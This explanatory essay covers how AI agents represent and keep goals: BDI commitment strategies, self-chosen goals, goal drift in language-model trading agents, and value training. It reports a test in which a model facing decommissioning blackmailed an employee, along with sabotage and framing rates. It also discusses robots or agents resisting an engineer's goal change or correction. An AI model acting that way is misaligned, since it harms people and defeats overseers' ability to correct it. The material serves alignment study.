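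These strategies are rules for keeping and dropping goals, but they aren't goals the robot has. A programmer chose the strategy, and the robot can't evaluate whether a different one would be better. Single-mindedness also doesn't give the robot a reason to stop an engineer from deleting its goal, because the rule covers only when the program itself will drop the goal. The robot would resist only if it could foresee the deletion and had a plan for preventing it.

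In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Georgeff tested how much persisting with a plan helps an agent. Their program moved around a simulated grid where holes appeared and vanished, and scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. They measured its effectiveness as the share of available points it scored. Bold versions, which finished a plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious versions spent too long reconsidering. Cautious versions tended to do better when the world changed fast.

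A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the robot collects dirty cups, each 20 seconds away, and there is a chance *h* each second that somebody else picks up the cup first. A bold robot goes all the way before it looks. A cautious robot keeps looking, which adds 2 seconds to the trip, but heads for another cup as soon as the first one is gone. Their hourly totals are

*Bold = 3600 × (1 − h)²⁰ / 20*

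*Cautious = 3600 × h(1 − h)²² / (1 − (1 − h)²²)*

| Chance per second of losing the cup | Bold robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 176 cups an hour | 162 cups an hour |
| 10% | 22 cups an hour | 39 cups an hour |

Kinny and Georgeff also found that the robot did better when it reconsidered in response to particular events, such as the target hole vanishing. A good commitment strategy therefore depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the goal.

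### Agents that choose their own goals

BDI programs usually get their desires from programmers and users. Other agents are built to set their own goals, so that they can keep learning when nobody gives them a task. These agents need a rule for scoring possible goals. One common rule favours learning progress, so the agent looks for situations in which its errors are shrinking. An agent that looked for large errors instead could get stuck watching static on a television, which it would never learn to predict.

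Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a more general approach. An ordinary objective function scores every agent by the same external standard, such as points in a game. A subjective function sets the agent's objectives, and it depends on the agent's own state, including what it has learned so far. In Gershman's model, the agent picks a goal, receives a reward of 1 for reaching it, and learns to predict how much reward it will get, with later rewards counting for less. It scores each goal *g* by how far the results should exceed its predictions. Added up over time, the expected prediction errors come to

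*U(g) = V(g) − V̂(g)*

Here *V* is the value the agent would really get by pursuing the goal, and *V̂* is the value it now predicts. Gershman also offers a mixed version that gives some weight, *α*, to value itself:

*αV(g) + (1 − α)U(g)*

Suppose the household robot has a free afternoon and three possible goals.

| Goal | *V* | *V̂* | *U* | Mixed score, *α* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the charger | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.23 |
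| Fold a towel | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Thread a needle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

A robot that chose activities by value alone would keep returning to its charger. Under either of Gershman's rules, the robot practises folding towels instead. Once it correctly predicts its success at folding them, *U* for towels falls to zero and the mixed score to 0.15, so it moves on to another activity.

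An agent that picks its own rewards could cheat by making everything rewarding. Gershman's rule discourages this, because the agent would soon predict those rewards and nothing would exceed its expectations. It is harder to see how the agent could know *V* in advance. If it already knew that it would do well at folding towels, it should have raised its prediction. It needs some other way to guess which goals will turn out better than it predicts. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and it is unclear how well it would work with a vast number of possible goals.

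*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that discovers goals by observing its own actions instead of choosing them. It starts with no notion of goals and learns to describe its actions as attempts to reach a particular state. In the paper's terms, the program adopts such a goal only if it then adjusts its behaviour to achieve it. Until then, the goal is only an interpretation, like a biographer's claim that Marta spent her life searching for a vocation.

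### Is the scoring rule a fixed goal about goals?

Gershman's rule lasts as long as the agent does and selects every other goal the agent pursues. Nothing the agent learns can change the rule, so it has the structure of nostalgebraist's wrapper. Gershman also points out that one can rewrite any two-level system like this as an ordinary single-level one by treating the agent's internal state as part of its environment. Formally, then, the agent has a fixed objective.

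However, this objective doesn't favour any particular state of the world. Two robots with the same rule but different experience could pursue different goals, and each would move on from a goal once it had mastered it. The rule ranks goals, but it rewards doing better than predicted, which a programmer can describe without mentioning goals about goals. In this respect it is like the rule many players followed in the alchemy game.

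It matters more whether the robot also plans around the rule. Suppose an engineer will replace the rule tomorrow with one that favours the charger. The robot in Gershman's model has no reason to interfere, because it doesn't choose among futures in which it has different rules. But a more capable robot might add up the pleasant surprises it expected over its whole future and foresee that the change would reduce them. The rule would then be a fixed top goal, and the robot would have the same reason to stop the engineer as the letter-transcribing agent that valued an outcome.

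### Goals written in a prompt

Many current agents run on language models, and their goals are mostly written as sentences. A user or company writes the goal in the system prompt, a set of instructions at the start of the text the model reads, and a record of the agent's work builds up after it. The agent has no separate store of intentions unless a developer adds one. Researchers call an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal "goal drift".

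Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They prompted each model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and messages from colleagues and investors pushed it towards the other goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, drift from the assigned goal ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when that goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Drift fell sharply when they stressed in the prompt that the assigned goal was the model's only one.

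The models did worse when they had to pursue profit temporarily as a means and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading for profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The models failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text, the models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. If this explanation is right, drift resembles a habit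 that continues after the goal behind it has changed.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift from the money in stocks that fitted the goal and in stocks that didn't:

*Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (fitting − not fitting) / total*

An agent with $80 of its $100 in stocks that fit its goal would score 0.2. All the models except GPT-4o mini scored close to zero for 30 rounds. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Several, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading tests. Models released since then may do better.

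In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the prompt from profit to emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. By the researchers' measure this was drift, even though the models were sticking to their old goal, like Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed robot. A low drift score is therefore good only if the agent is also ready to change its goal when it should. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no agreed criterion for deciding whether an agent has kept a goal or drifted from it.

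*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that agents did worse when users revised or withdrew requests partway through a task. Much of the loss remained when these conversations were compared with equally long ones that had no such changes. The agents often correctly left a cancelled goal out of their final answer, but in one set of tasks a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place. The robot would make the same kind of mistake if Marta asked it to move her eight o'clock call to nine and it changed the time of her father's tablets instead.

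*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls this sort of failure "binding drift", in which an agent still has its goal but loses track of what the goal is about. In "commitment drift", the intention is missing from the text the agent is working from. Agents can also lose sight of the overall goal because they are absorbed in a part of it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks other agents' results and rejects ones that are already good enough.

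A developer could reduce some of these problems by borrowing from BDI programs and storing each goal outside the model, along with its object and the conditions for dropping it. The model would still have to judge whether those conditions were met, so it could make the same mistake as the robot that took a cereal box for the parcel.

Prompts can also conflict with what a model learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes tests of three models on pairs of conflicting values, such as convenience and security. The models readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but were less likely to break instructions that protected these values. Whether an assigned goal lasts may therefore depend on the values the model already has.

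### Training a model in values

Developers try to shape these standing values. *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it plays a large part in their training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching such values. The work was a response to tests with fictional scenarios in which older models had sometimes behaved very badly. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests faced decommissioning. It reasoned that it could then no longer serve that goal, and decided to blackmail an employee over his affair. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

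| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice also carried over best to a broader set of tests, while training on dilemmas like those in the test mostly taught the model to pass that test. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

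In a sample the researchers published, a model trained on the advice faced the same shutdown and decided to comply. Its reasoning included "The integrity with which I pursue goals matters", which is close to Grietzer's idea of promoting a value in ways consistent with that value. The model still had its goal, but no longer took it to justify every means of protecting it. One sample can't show how often models reason this way.

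The models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. They may have learned to describe a character with good values without fully taking on that character, somewhat like a person who rates a goal as important but doesn't pursue it.

OpenAI had less success training models on documents. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain why their results differ.

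Evidence from Anthropic has also become less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, since a model can pass all the tests its developers thought of and still behave differently elsewhere. Lindsey adds that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is harder to learn what they are aiming at by reading that reasoning.

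### Doing what is appropriate

Another approach bases sensible behaviour on learned patterns rather than on pursuing the right outcomes. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), much of what people do is a kind of pattern completion. They do what someone like them does in a situation like this, as they have learned from their culture and from other people's approval and disapproval. Marta lowers her voice on a ward at night without working out how much sleep her patients will gain.

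An agent designed on this model would learn what people expect in each setting. The household robot might joke with Marta's father over breakfast but not while a nurse is changing his dressing. It wouldn't need to measure humour and dignity on a common scale to do this. In a later paper on the theory, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers shouldn't expect everyone to agree on one set of values, and should let communities adapt systems to their own norms.

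This suits language models, which learn by completing patterns in human writing. But pattern-matching is also the most likely cause of goal drift. When a model takes over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini and keeps the wrong stocks, it is continuing what its predecessor did. Similarly, a new doctor on a ward where nobody washes their hands could harm her patients by doing as her colleagues do. A defender of the theory can reply that medicine as a whole has better norms than that ward. The agent then needs a way to tell which norms to follow, and an outcome such as fewer infections may be the best guide.

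### Choosing between representations

Each of these designs makes some things easier for a developer and others harder.

| What the agent has | Makes easy | Makes hard | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state to achieve | Checking success and finding new means | Ruling out every bad means | Takes a harmful shortcut |
| A state to maintain | Responding to disturbances for years | Knowing when the job no longer matters | Heats an empty house |
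| An activity to perform | Stopping on time | Specifying how to do it well | Goes through the motions |
| A social commitment | Letting people rely on it | Listing the exceptions | Keeps its word when it should ask for release |
| A rule for choosing goals | Learning without instructions | Predicting what it will take up | Practises skills nobody needs |
| Trained values | Covering situations nobody listed | Checking what it has learned | Behaves well only in familiar settings |
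| A sense of what is appropriate | Adapting to local customs | Acting where no custom exists | Copies bad customs |

The household robot would probably need several of these at once, and they can conflict. If Marta's father falls at eight o'clock, the robot should call an ambulance before it rings Marta about the tablets. A programmer can foresee that case and add falls to the list of things that override an intention. For conflicts nobody foresaw, the robot would have to rely on its trained values or its sense of what is appropriate. It could settle all these conflicts without a goal about its goals. It would need such a goal only if it had to decide for itself which jobs were worth taking on, and Marta and her father can decide that for it.
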